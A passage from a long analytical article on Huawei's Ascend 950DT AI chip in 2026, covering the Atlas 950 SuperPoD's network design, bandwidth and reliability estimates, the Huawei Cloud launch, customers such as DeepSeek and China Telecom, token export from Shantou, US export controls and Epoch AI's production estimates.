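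Carmakers would have more of this work to do on the 950DT. A company that trains in 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C would lose peak speed if it moved its software over unchanged. To gain from the new chip's arithmetic, it would have to switch much of its training to FP8 and check that the resulting model recognises pedestrians and road signs as well as before. Great Wall Motor, Dongfeng Nissan and Changan spoke at the forum, but 环球网's account mentions no plans by them to use the 950DT.

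## July 2026: joining the chips into clusters

Six weeks after Chen's speech, Huawei showed the large machine it builds from the 950DT. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD on display at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July had 16 compute cabinets with 64 chips each, or 1,024 in all, according to ifeng's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). It was an eighth of the size that Xu had announced ten months earlier:

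| | Announced in September 2025 | Shown in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Cabinets | 128 for computing, 32 for communications | 16 for computing |
| FP8 arithmetic | 8 EFLOPS | 1 EFLOPS |
| Memory | 1,152 TB on the chips | 256 TB of address space |

The smaller size may only reflect how much fits on a trade fair stand. ifeng still gives 8,192 chips as the maximum, as did TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) earlier in the year. But Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists only two sizes, 64 and 1,024 chips. Huawei may have scaled back the next generation too. Xu planned to put 15,488 Ascend 960s in one SuperPoD, but Huawei now plans a 4,096-chip system.

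Even the 1 EFLOPS figure is rounded up from 0.94 EFLOPS, the total for sixteen cabinets at the 58.8 PFLOPS each that Huawei lists for FP8. The cabinet figure equals 919 TFLOPS per chip, which exactly matches the rate of the version with 32 working subsystems.

Xu announced a SuperCluster made of 64 full-sized SuperPoDs, also due in the fourth quarter of 2026. It would have more than 520,000 chips in over 10,000 cabinets. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one SuperCluster would use more than a year and a half of production at that rate.

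### What the 256 TB includes

The chips' own memory is far too small to make up 256 TB. With 144 GB each, 1,024 chips would have 147 TB, and the product specifications list only the 96 GB version. Most of the rest must be ordinary memory attached to the host processors (CPUs). Each cabinet has 16 CPUs and up to 192 slots for 64 GB memory modules:

- memory on the AI chips: 16 cabinets × 64 × 96 GB = 98 TB
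- memory on the CPUs: 16 cabinets × 192 × 64 GB = 197 TB

*IndexServe* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the older 384-chip system, where the network connects both kinds of memory.

The total is 295 TB, which still doesn't match the 256 TB figure. That figure is probably the size of the address space, meaning the number of bytes the system can give their own addresses, rather than the amount of installed memory. A 48-bit address can distinguish 2^48 bytes, which is exactly 256 TB in the binary units used for memory. Filling 160 of the 192 slots would also give 256 TB in those units, but that would be an odd configuration to advertise.

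A DDR5 module at Huawei's listed rate delivers about 51 GB/s, so a cabinet's 192 modules deliver at most 9.8 TB/s, compared with 256 TB/s from the memory on its 64 AI chips. The CPUs would hold two thirds of the data but supply less than 4% of the bandwidth. The DDR5 is fast enough for the caches of paused conversations or the huge tables of a recommendation system, but much too slow for weights that a chip has to read for every token.

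### UnifiedBus and the layout of the network

Most AI data centres use several kinds of link. PCIe connects a CPU to its accelerators, NVLink connects Nvidia's chips to one another, and InfiniBand or Ethernet connects the servers. Converting data as it passes between these links takes time. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that UnifiedBus, a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging data, replaces all of them inside a SuperPoD. It also gives all the connected memory one set of addresses. According to *UBEP* (2026), a chip can then read from or write to another device with the same load and store operations it uses for its own memory.

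According to Xu, Huawei began this work in 2019 to compensate for its lack of advanced manufacturing. CloudMatrix 384 uses version 1.0, and in September 2025 Huawei published the specifications of version 2.0 for other companies to adopt. Epoch AI warns against taking the name too literally. Huawei's current systems still have separate networks for some traffic, and distant chips take longer to reach than near ones even when they share a protocol.

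Liao and colleagues, who all work at Huawei, describe a network with three levels:

1. A cabinet holds eight boards with eight chips each. Every chip has a direct cable to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. It reaches the remaining 49 chips through one chip in between. This takes 448 connections, while linking every pair directly would take 2,016.
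2. Sixteen cabinets stand in a four-by-four grid. Each has direct links to the three others in its row and the three in its column. Together they form a pod of 1,024 chips.
3. Large switches connect up to eight pods, or 8,192 chips.

The actual product seems to skip the second level. Slides that Huawei (2025) presented at Hot Chips, a chip conference, show 128 cabinets connected by a single layer of 128 optically linked switches. This fits better with Xu's 32 communications cabinets and with the product specifications, which call the links between cabinets "all-optical". If the product does use a single layer, a chip can reach one at the far end of the hall as easily as one in the next cabinet, and the main division in the network is between chips in the same cabinet and chips in different cabinets.

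Huawei chose direct cables to save money. Liao and colleagues estimate that a conventional network, in which switches give every chip full bandwidth to every other, would account for 67% of the cost of a large system, while their design would account for 20%. The estimate uses Huawei's internal prices. The saving also depends partly on short electrical cables between cabinets, which the product doesn't seem to have.

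### What 2 TB/s per chip means

The product specifications list 1.68 TB/s, not the 2 TB/s that Xu announced. They mark the figure as bidirectional, so a chip can send and receive 0.84 TB/s each way at the same time. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* give a matching total of 13.4 TB/s for eight chips. The reduction may come from leaving some connections unused. Liao and colleagues' chip has 72 lanes, and using 60 of them would lower 2 TB/s to about 1.68 TB/s.

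Huawei also advertises 1.72 PB/s for the whole 1,024-chip system, which is 1,024 times 1.68 TB/s. This is the total bandwidth of the chips' connections into and out of the network. It doesn't measure how much data the network can carry from one part of the system to another.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei has not published the two measurements that would show this. One is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. The other is pairwise bandwidth, the rate between two given chips.

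A rough estimate based on the published designs is that each chip can send about 0.36 TB/s when all 64 chips in a cabinet send equal amounts of data to one another. The 128 switches in the Hot Chips slides handle 100 terabits per second each. Divided among 8,192 chips, that is about 0.2 TB/s per chip for traffic that leaves the cabinet, which leaves about 0.64 TB/s for the direct cables inside it. Most of the data sent within the cabinet has to cross two cables, and the average is 1.78, so the estimate is 0.64 ÷ 1.78.

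| Bandwidth per chip, one direction | Atlas 950 | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia Blackwell NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the network | 0.84 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| All chips in a cabinet exchanging data | about 0.36 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| To other cabinets | about 0.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s |

The estimates for the Atlas 950 suggest that it gives up some of the older system's uniform connections between chips to fit more of them, though the estimates could be well off if Huawei changed the design. *StrataCL* (2026) describes two levels of switches in CloudMatrix 384, one joining the eight chips of a server and one joining the servers. Liao and colleagues partly make up for the low bandwidth of the direct cables with a routing method that splits data over several paths, including detours through idle neighbours.

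### Nvidia's rack and Google's pod

Nvidia concentrates its bandwidth in a much smaller group of chips. In the Blackwell NVL72, all 72 chips can exchange data with one another at full speed at the same time. Outside the rack, the rate falls to a ninth of that. A programmer therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic within 72 chips, but can ignore where in the rack each chip sits. The next generation, Rubin, doubles the rate inside the rack to 1.8 TB/s.

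Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) reported that Huawei expected its systems to compete with Rubin. Xu said the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack. The rack was then called the NVL144 because Nvidia counted dies instead of packages. That ratio implies about 1.2 EFLOPS for the Nvidia rack, so the 16 cabinets shown in Shanghai have less FP8 computing power than one Nvidia rack.

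Huawei calls the Atlas 950 "the largest SuperPoD" on its product page, and Xu expected it to remain the world's most powerful for years, but neither claim holds if Google's systems count. Google connects 9,216 of its Ironwood chips in one system, according to Epoch AI. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists 4.6 PFLOPS of FP8 per chip, or about 42 EFLOPS for the whole system, and 1.77 PB of shared memory. Even Huawei's full-sized version would have a fifth of the computing power and two thirds of the memory. Google's layout also has limits, since each chip connects only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid and communication overhead depends heavily on position.

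### Which jobs suit the layout

Huawei's layout works well when most data moves between nearby chips. Liao and colleagues found this pattern in the training of an in-house mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights. About 53% of the traffic came from tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix over several chips that must combine their results at every layer. Another 44% came from splitting long texts among chips. Both usually involve groups of 8 to 64 chips, which fit in a cabinet. Data parallelism, in which groups of chips train on different examples and then combine their adjustments to the weights, sends data over long distances but made up only 1.3% of the traffic.

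Traffic between experts made up 1.5%, but it can matter much more in other models and in decode. The experts that a token needs may be on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens out and collect the results at every layer. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip fewer weights to read at every step, but more tokens have to travel further.

Suppose a model has 400 billion expert weights of one byte each and 60 layers, and sends each token to eight experts. Each chip serves 64 users, and a token is a list of 7,000 numbers that takes one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Each chip then sends about 0.65 GB per decode step. With the estimated bandwidths above, the times per step are:

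| Chips sharing the experts | Expert weights per chip | Reading the weights | Exchanging tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one board) | 50 GB | 12.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 64 (one cabinet) | 6.3 GB | 1.6 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 256 (four cabinets) | 1.6 GB | 0.4 ms | 2.4 ms |

Going from a board to a whole cabinet cuts the total from about 14 ms to 3.4 ms and frees 44 GB on each chip for conversation caches. Four cabinets save only another 0.6 ms. For a model four times as large, going from one cabinet to four would cut the total from about 8 ms to 4 ms. So very large models can benefit from more than one cabinet, but a medium-sized one gets most of the benefit from the first 64 chips. The example leaves out the caches and the delay in starting each exchange. At 3 microseconds per round trip, that delay would add perhaps 0.2 ms.

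On the same assumptions, 64 chips in a Blackwell rack would exchange their tokens in about 0.7 ms, but 256 chips across several racks would need nearly 5 ms. Huawei's network is slower than Nvidia's within a cabinet but faster between cabinets.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth. It cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in this kind of work are only two bytes long, which would make the number of messages per second matter more than bandwidth. But two bytes can hardly hold a token's data, which runs to thousands of numbers, and Liao and colleagues' own analysis gives 10.5 MB per transfer between experts in training. The two-byte messages may be signals that data has arrived, in which case both short delays and bandwidth would matter.

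The layout is worst for jobs that need heavy traffic between cabinets, such as tensor parallelism over more than 64 chips, which very long texts can require. In Liao and colleagues' simulations with texts of 64,000 to 10 million tokens, doubling the bandwidth between cabinets sped up training by 1.85%, so the penalty seems small if the software places the work well. Poor placement could slow training much more. This is a practical problem for cloud providers, because a customer who rents 64 chips may get them from several half-empty cabinets. Liao and colleagues used switches at the top level partly so that cloud operators could divide the system among customers more freely.

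### What researchers have measured

No one seems to have published measurements of a complete Atlas 950 SuperPoD running a model. In 2025, Xu projected that the 8,192-chip version would reach 4.91 million tokens per second in training and 19.6 million in inference, but he didn't name the models.

Xu's projections imply that each 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. He expected the new system to train 17 times as fast as the older 384-chip system, but it has 21 times as many chips. The projected inference speed, with the help of 4-bit arithmetic, is 26.5 times as high, or about 24% higher per chip, which is close to the 25% increase in memory bandwidth.

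Liao and colleagues also had no full-sized system, so they simulated one with software they had checked against prototype hardware. Their network trained models at 93% to 96% of the speed of a conventional switched one. When they increased the number of chips 64-fold, to about 64,000, each chip kept more than 95% of its speed.

Real measurements come from the older system. Li (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*, reports that Huawei has put more than 750 of these systems into commercial use. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion weights on 384 Ascend 910Cs at 421,000 tokens per second, or about 1,100 per chip. Their method divides the weights among the chips, and each chip fetches the missing parts just before it needs them. This fetching and the matching exchange of results took 2.9% of the time.

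The low share, 2.9%, is a good result for the network, but the test used no more chips than one full pod contains. Sun and colleagues say links between pods are about ten times slower. The figure also covers only the traffic from dividing up the weights and excludes traffic between experts.

The share of the chips' peak speed that the job used depends on how many weights each token passes through, so it can't be calculated from tokens per second alone. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If each token used 30 billion of the 505 billion weights, which is only a guess, the job would need 76 PFLOPS, a quarter of the system's 300.

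Software made a large difference in the same tests. On eight chips, Sun and colleagues' system took 29.7% less time per training step than the standard PyTorch method for dividing weights. On 64 chips, it took 25.5% less than a setup based on Megatron, a widely used training framework. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, but they have published the code, so others can check the results.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a harder job on the older system, which was to further train all the weights in DeepSeek's V4 models. The team rewrote slow low-level routines for Ascend, partly with an AI agent it built for the purpose. Pods of 384 chips can therefore train very large models, but doing so still takes a lot of engineering. Whether this carries over to the Atlas 950 depends on how well the software handles that system's less even network.

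### Power, cooling and failures

An Atlas 950 cabinet uses about 100 kW, according to Huawei, so the 16 in Shanghai would need 1.6 MW. The 128 compute cabinets of the full version would need about 13 MW, and the SuperCluster more than 800 MW, not counting the communications cabinets. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) quotes an executive at Moore Threads, a rival Chinese chipmaker, as saying that ordinary Chinese cabinets used 6 kW two or three years ago and dense ones now reach 48 kW. Huawei's cabinet uses about twice as much as those dense ones.

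The cabinets need liquid as well as air cooling to remove this much heat, and each weighs 1.7 tonnes on less than a square metre of floor. Many existing data centres could not house one without being rebuilt. For those data centres, Huawei showed a smaller air-cooled system, the Atlas 850E, at the same event. It connects up to 96 chips.

As systems grow, each failure can stop more equipment, and failures become more frequent. The Moore Threads executive told Yang that one broken card used to affect a server with eight cards, but can now stop equipment worth more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Assuming each chip fails once in ten years on average, a system with 1,024 chips would have a failure about every three and a half days, and one with 8,192 chips would have a failure about every 11 hours.

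Liao and colleagues add a spare 65th chip to each cabinet. When one of the other 64 fails, the system turns on the spare and redirects the failed chip's traffic to it through a switch. This adds a short delay, but the job can continue with 64 chips. The Hot Chips slides include the spare, while the product specifications list only 64 chips per cabinet.

Liao and colleagues estimate that the network alone would fail once every 98.5 hours in a system of about 8,000 chips, compared with once every 13.8 hours in a conventional design. If each repair takes 75 minutes, the network would be available 98.8% of the time instead of 91.6%. Almost all of the difference comes from using fewer optical links, since optical links account for 574 of the conventional design's 633 expected failures per year.

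The real Atlas 950 relies on optical links between cabinets, so it may not do as well as the estimate. Xu said Huawei had made these links 100 times more reliable, with faults detected and traffic rerouted within about 100 nanoseconds. If that is true, even a conventional number of optical links would cause only about six failures a year. Huawei has not published failure rates from working systems to confirm this.

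## August to December 2026: what went on sale and who uses it

Chen promised in June that the Ascend 950DT would go online on Huawei Cloud in August, but there seems to be no public record that it did. Huawei may still have met the date, because a private trial with a few carmakers would have needed no public notice. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it did.

The first dated events came in September, at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai:

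| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September | Huawei says Ascend 950 SuperPoDs are in commercial use |
| September | A 950DT cluster starts up at China Telecom in Shanghai |
| 30 September | Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 cluster service opens in China |
| mid-November | A 950DT cluster for foreign customers starts up in Shantou |
| 30 November | The cloud service opens to customers abroad |

Huawei Cloud's chief executive, Zhou Yuefeng, set the two opening dates for the cloud service in a speech on 18 September. TechNode reported on 1 December that both openings had happened on schedule, but named no customers.

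According to ifeng, Huawei formally put two complete systems, the Atlas 950 and the air-cooled Atlas 850E, on sale during the September conference. Buyers could order them about two weeks before the cluster service opened, although Chen's speech had suggested that cloud customers would get the 950DT first.

Both dates were still ahead of the roadmap's fourth quarter, though the cloud service beat it by only a single day.

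It is unclear how many of the new machines were running by then. Rotating chairman Wang Tao told the conference that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had begun commercial use "at scale", according to 钛媒体's *华为汪涛：昇腾超节点部署超过1000套，昇腾950超节点已规模商用* (2026). He also said Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend SuperPoDs for over 370 customers, according to *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026). That total covers all generations. In July, Huawei had counted more than 750 of the older 384-chip systems, so at first sight about 250 could be new.

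The 250 systems can't all have been large. At 1,024 chips each, they would have needed 256,000 950DT chips, 80% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year. Customers probably kept buying the older system, and some of the new systems may have had only one or two cabinets.

### What the cloud service offers

Huawei Cloud rents out a cluster of 1,024 cards that delivers up to 2 EFLOPS at 4-bit precision, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Its FP8 rate and address space match those of the machine Huawei showed in July. Huawei also says customers can train large models on it from start to finish without extra work to adapt them to the cluster, which presumably means they don't have to divide a job among the machines themselves. A customer coming from Nvidia would still have to move its software to CANN.

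环球网's *华为云企业级AI产品全面落地 昇腾950智算集群服务9月底商用* (2026) lists the other claims: 20% more tokens than the previous generation, 40 days of stable training, and recovery from a failure within 10 minutes.

The 20% gain is surprisingly low. It probably doesn't compare whole clusters, because going from 384 chips to 1,024 would alone multiply output by about 2.7. If it is a gain per chip, it is less than the 25% increase in memory bandwidth from the 910C to the 950DT, which should speed up decode by about that much without any new software. Yet Huawei credits the gain to better scheduling, caching and algorithms. Huawei may have counted only the software's contribution and excluded the new chip's, or the chip may gain less in practice than its specifications suggest. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou said "at least" 20%, which is consistent with either explanation.

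Huawei had published more specific numbers in June, when it launched what is probably the same product under the name AICS Lingqu (Lingqu is the Chinese name of UnifiedBus). 凤凰网科技's *华为云发布Agentic AI系列新品 推出200EFLOPS算力集群* (2026) gives these:

- less than 10 milliseconds to generate each token
- 5 million tokens per second for every 1,000 cards
- 99.95% availability for online services, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime a month

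The throughput comes to 5,000 tokens per second per card, about twice what Xu projected in 2025 for the full-sized Atlas 950. If both speed figures hold at once, each card serves 50 users, and each user gets 100 tokens per second, or one every 10 milliseconds. A 950DT can read at most 40 GB from its memory in that time, so even if it read only the users' caches, each cache would have to be smaller than 0.8 GB. This is possible for a model with small caches and its weights spread over many chips. But Huawei may have measured the two figures separately, since a system usually has to be lightly loaded to give each user the fastest response and full to reach its highest total throughput.

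The reliability claims are easier to believe. The previous section's assumption of one failure per chip every ten years gives about 11 failures in 40 days on 1,024 chips. "Stable" therefore can't mean that nothing breaks, unless Huawei's chips are much more reliable than that. It more likely means that the job keeps resuming. Training software saves its progress at intervals, and after a failure it restarts from the last saved point. If it saves once an hour, each failure costs 10 minutes of recovery and on average 30 minutes of repeated work:

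- 11 failures × 40 minutes ≈ 7 hours, or about 0.8% of 40 days

That would be a small loss. Huawei says the recovery system has five levels, presumably so that a minor fault doesn't restart the whole cluster. The system may have little to do with the new chip, since in June Yinwang had already claimed recovery within 10 minutes, almost certainly on older cards.

### Which chip customers get, and at what price

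Huawei's announcement refers only to the "Ascend 950", which could mean the 950DT, the 950PR or a mixture. Both chips use the same processor, so neither the arithmetic rates nor the 256 TB of address space shows which is meant.

The service very probably runs on the 950DT. Its 1,024-card cluster has the same specifications as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, so it is almost certainly that system, which Huawei's product pages list with 96 GB per chip. Huawei sells the 950DT, but not the 950PR, with 96 GB. The emphasis on long training runs also suggests the 950DT. Huawei Cloud could still add 950PRs to handle prefill for customers who serve models. If the service does run on the 950DT, the chip reached Huawei Cloud by 30 September.

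Huawei does not seem to have published a rental price, but the price of the card allows a rough estimate. At September's 250,000 yuan, a 950DT running continuously for four years costs about 7 yuan (roughly $1) per hour, and a full cluster about 7,300 yuan per hour. A customer would also pay for the network, buildings, electricity, idle time and Huawei's profit, but Huawei gets the chips at cost.

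### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known user of the Ascend 950. It failed to train R2 on older Ascend chips, but Huawei's newer chips could run its V4 model from the day of the model's release.

A failed chip can stop a whole training job, but a chip that fails while serving a model makes only a few users wait or repeat a question. Training also needs numerically sound routines for calculating gradients, which serving doesn't need. Running V4 on the Ascend 950 therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek has solved the problems it had with R2, and there seems to be no public evidence that it has trained a leading model on the 950DT.

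DeepSeek had too few chips to serve its models. According to Eastmoney, the company expected the price of V4's Pro version to fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. A large price cut would therefore be one of the few signs visible to outsiders that the chips had arrived, although competition could also lower prices.

DeepSeek also plans to install far more 950DTs of its own, at least 160,000, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a September Bloomberg report relayed by ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At 64 chips and 100 kW per cabinet, they would fill 2,500 Atlas 950 cabinets and use about 250 MW, excluding networking and cooling. That is as many chips as in 156 of the clusters that Huawei Cloud rents out.

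AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), a short summary of a Taiwanese news report, puts the value at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. That looks low next to other prices for the same chip:

| Price per chip | Value of 160,000 chips |
|---|---|
| $16,000, implied by AsiaAI.FYI | $2.6 billion |
| $20,000, assumed by Epoch AI | $3.2 billion |
| 250,000 yuan, the price in September | about $6 billion |

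DeepSeek may have negotiated a large discount or agreed a price before prices rose in the summer. Someone may also have multiplied the number of chips by an old estimate.

Delivery is more uncertain than price. The plan would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei has many other customers. AsiaAI.FYI lists long delivery times and weaker performance among the drawbacks DeepSeek accepted. The chips will therefore probably arrive over a year or more, and Huawei expects to have the faster 960DT ready by early 2027. DeepSeek might then prefer to switch part of its order to the 960DT, if its contract allows it.

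### The Shanghai cluster and the telecoms companies

China's state-owned telecoms companies run large data centres and rent out computing power, so they are both Huawei's customers and its competitors in the cloud. In September, Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started up a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster with room for 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews. Its size and cooling match those of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

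The Shanghai cluster is the earliest 950DT cluster outside Huawei that has been publicly reported. ServerNews, relaying the South China Morning Post, opens its article by calling the November cluster in Shantou the first in China built on the chip, but it dates the Shanghai cluster to September in the same article. The narrower claim in its headline, that Shantou has the first such cluster for export, does hold up.

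China Telecom may have gone well beyond 1,024 chips since then. 中财网 reported in a market note on 30 November that a China Telecom pool of 10,000 cards uses Ascend 950 SuperPoDs. The note doesn't give the pool's location or the version of the chip, so the pool could be an extension of the Shanghai cluster or a separate project.

According to the same note, China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, sought more than 72,000 Ascend cards in two rounds of purchasing, with bids of 11.7 billion yuan. This comes to about 162,000 yuan per card, roughly midway between September's prices for the 950PR and the 950DT. The order could include both, or the bids could cover older cards and their servers. Either way, it is a large purchase by a company that intends to use the cards, whereas many of the other reported deals are only plans.

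### Shantou and the export of tokens

The new cluster stands at the cable landing station in Shantou, a port city in Guangdong province where some of China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. It cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), and Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry operates it. Huawei and several other Chinese companies set up the project.

Its business is what Chinese officials and companies call token export. A user abroad sends a request to a model, and servers in China compute the answer and send only that back. Text suits this because an answer of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes. Distance therefore matters more than cable capacity, though the delay it adds is small. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the cable route between Shantou and Singapore is perhaps 3,500 kilometres long, a round trip takes about 35 milliseconds. The user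 notices this delay mainly before the first word, because the rest of the answer arrives in a steady stream.

In April, before the 950DT arrived, Shantou completed a trial of the full process, from generating tokens to sending data legally across the border, and users in parts of Southeast Asia began using the city's AI services, according to Invest in China's *Tokens are China's next goldmine*. The 950DT cluster therefore expanded a business that already existed, at least on a small scale.

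Huawei has not said how many chips the cluster has, but its 1 billion yuan cost would have covered at most 4,000 at September's 950DT price. Since that cost also includes the building, network and cooling, the cluster seems more likely to have one or two systems of 1,024 chips. DeepSeek's planned data centre would be at least 40 times as large as a 4,000-chip cluster.

Other cities have similar plans. An official in Lingang, a free-trade area of Shanghai, told Yicai Global that customers would pay in China, which would keep the tax revenue there (*Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services*). Companies in Lingang had already received requests from Cambodia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and from Europe and the United States. One was to process cultural data on Angkor for game and film studios.

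Huawei can earn money abroad while keeping its chips in China, where its engineers can maintain them and Chinese customers can use them whenever foreign demand is low. But foreign customers must send their data to China, which many banks, hospitals and governments could not accept at any price.

### Chips in other countries

It is much less certain that any 950DTs are working outside China. Foreign customers can use the cloud service that opened on 30 November, but Huawei could run it entirely from data centres in China.

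Huawei has considered many places for a local service. In June, it was considering Ascend chips for its data centres in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). In November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) named Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as sites for new investment in data centres with the 950DT. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

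There was also a rumour in July that a South Korean cloud company had ordered 2,000 Ascend 950 chips, and that Huawei was working on deals in Russia and Malaysia. Li notes that no official source had confirmed it. Even if it is true, the Korean order would be less than 1% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for the year.

Foreign buyers also have to consider US law. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because the chips were probably designed or made with US technology without the necessary licence. US rules forbid people to buy, use or service goods they know to be the product of a violation. The bureau at first said this applied "anywhere in the world", then removed those words from its announcement. The bureau gave the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The 950DT did not exist yet, but the same reasoning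 would probably apply to it, because SMIC still relies on some American equipment.

Within days, China's commerce ministry called the warning an abuse of export controls and said that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with business in both countries could therefore be penalized in the United States for using Ascend chips and, at least in theory, in China for refusing them because of the US guidance.

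Token export reduces the legal risk because the foreign customer never buys or handles a chip, but it may not remove it. The US rule covers use as well as purchase, and someone who rents a whole cluster in Shantou is arguably using its chips. A person who sends a question to a chatbot is a much less likely target.

### Why the new US rules increase demand

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad and send their work over the network, as Shantou's customers now do in the opposite direction. Export controls traditionally cover goods that cross a border, and renting the chips did not move any goods across one.

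A new ban stops companies from renting remote access to Nvidia chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to ServerNews. The same article also mentions a new ban on deliveries of the H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with larger and faster memory. That ban affects companies that had hoped to buy Nvidia chips.

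Lau's two predictions are consistent with what is known about Huawei's supply. Companies that lose access to Nvidia chips will want more Ascends, particularly the 950DT, because the work they did abroad probably included training. But Huawei can't quickly make more 950DTs because it lacks the high-bandwidth memory. The main effects in the first months are therefore likely to be further price rises and longer waits. Smaller companies will probably be affected most, since DeepSeek and the telecoms companies can order tens of thousands of chips at a time. Renting from Huawei Cloud may be the only way for smaller companies to get any.

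In the longer term, the bans remove one of the main reasons for Chinese developers to put off moving to CANN. A company that could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had little need to rewrite its routines for Ascend. Once it has rewritten them, it also has less reason to go back to Nvidia if the US relaxes the rules.

The extra demand at home also means Huawei gives up more by selling abroad, since a Chinese company would probably have paid a high price for each 950DT that Huawei sends to Brazil or reserves for foreign users in Shantou. Huawei may accept this to win foreign customers early, but its foreign sales will probably stay small as long as the shortage lasts.

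## Late 2026: how many can be made and how they compare with Nvidia

How long Huawei's shortage lasts depends mostly on memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached this figure by working out how much memory of each type Huawei could get and which chips could use it:

| Chip | Source of the memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Combined bandwidth |
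|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.4 million TB/s |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 million TB/s |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 million TB/s |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.9 million TB/s |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, based on peak FP8 rates (or 16-bit rates for the 910C, which lacks native FP8). The 950DT makes up about a fifth of the chips and of their total computing power, but a third of their memory bandwidth.

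### How the estimate works

Epoch AI took the largest number in the table, 750,000 950PRs, from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's shipping plans. It did not calculate the number from memory supply, and checked only that the memory maker CXMT produced enough LPDDR for that many chips.

For the 910C, Epoch AI started with the 280,000 chips that Huawei's leftover HBM stockpile could support. It added 150,000 because it assumed that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

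The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM takes four steps:

1. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026.
2. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so wafers started after about July do not count towards 2026. Together with the gradual increase in step 1, this cuts the result to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would give over a full year.
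3. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer that makes a tenth as much.
4. Every 950DT is the 96 GB version, with four stacks of 24 GB.

These numbers imply a low yield. A quarter of a year's production at 30,000 wafers a month is 90,000 wafers, and Huawei's share together with XMC's output would be about 77,000. That is roughly three chips, or 100 working memory dies, per wafer. A wafer has room for around 500 dies of the usual HBM size, so Epoch AI seems to expect manufacturers to lose about four fifths of them in production, stacking and packaging. This is plausible for a new production line, but if they lost only three fifths, the number of chips would double.

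The choice of version matters too. If Huawei made only 144 GB chips, the same Chinese memory would be enough for 160,000.

The figure for smuggled HBM is the most uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from jumps in CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue, assuming that the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei. But Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) suggests that grey-market prices are much higher. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the estimate would fall from 80,000 chips to about 27,000. It could also be too low, because Epoch AI counted only two distributors and there may be others.

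### How far to trust it

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 looks like a sound starting point. The research firm IDC counted almost the same number, 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China that year, according to 华尔街见闻.

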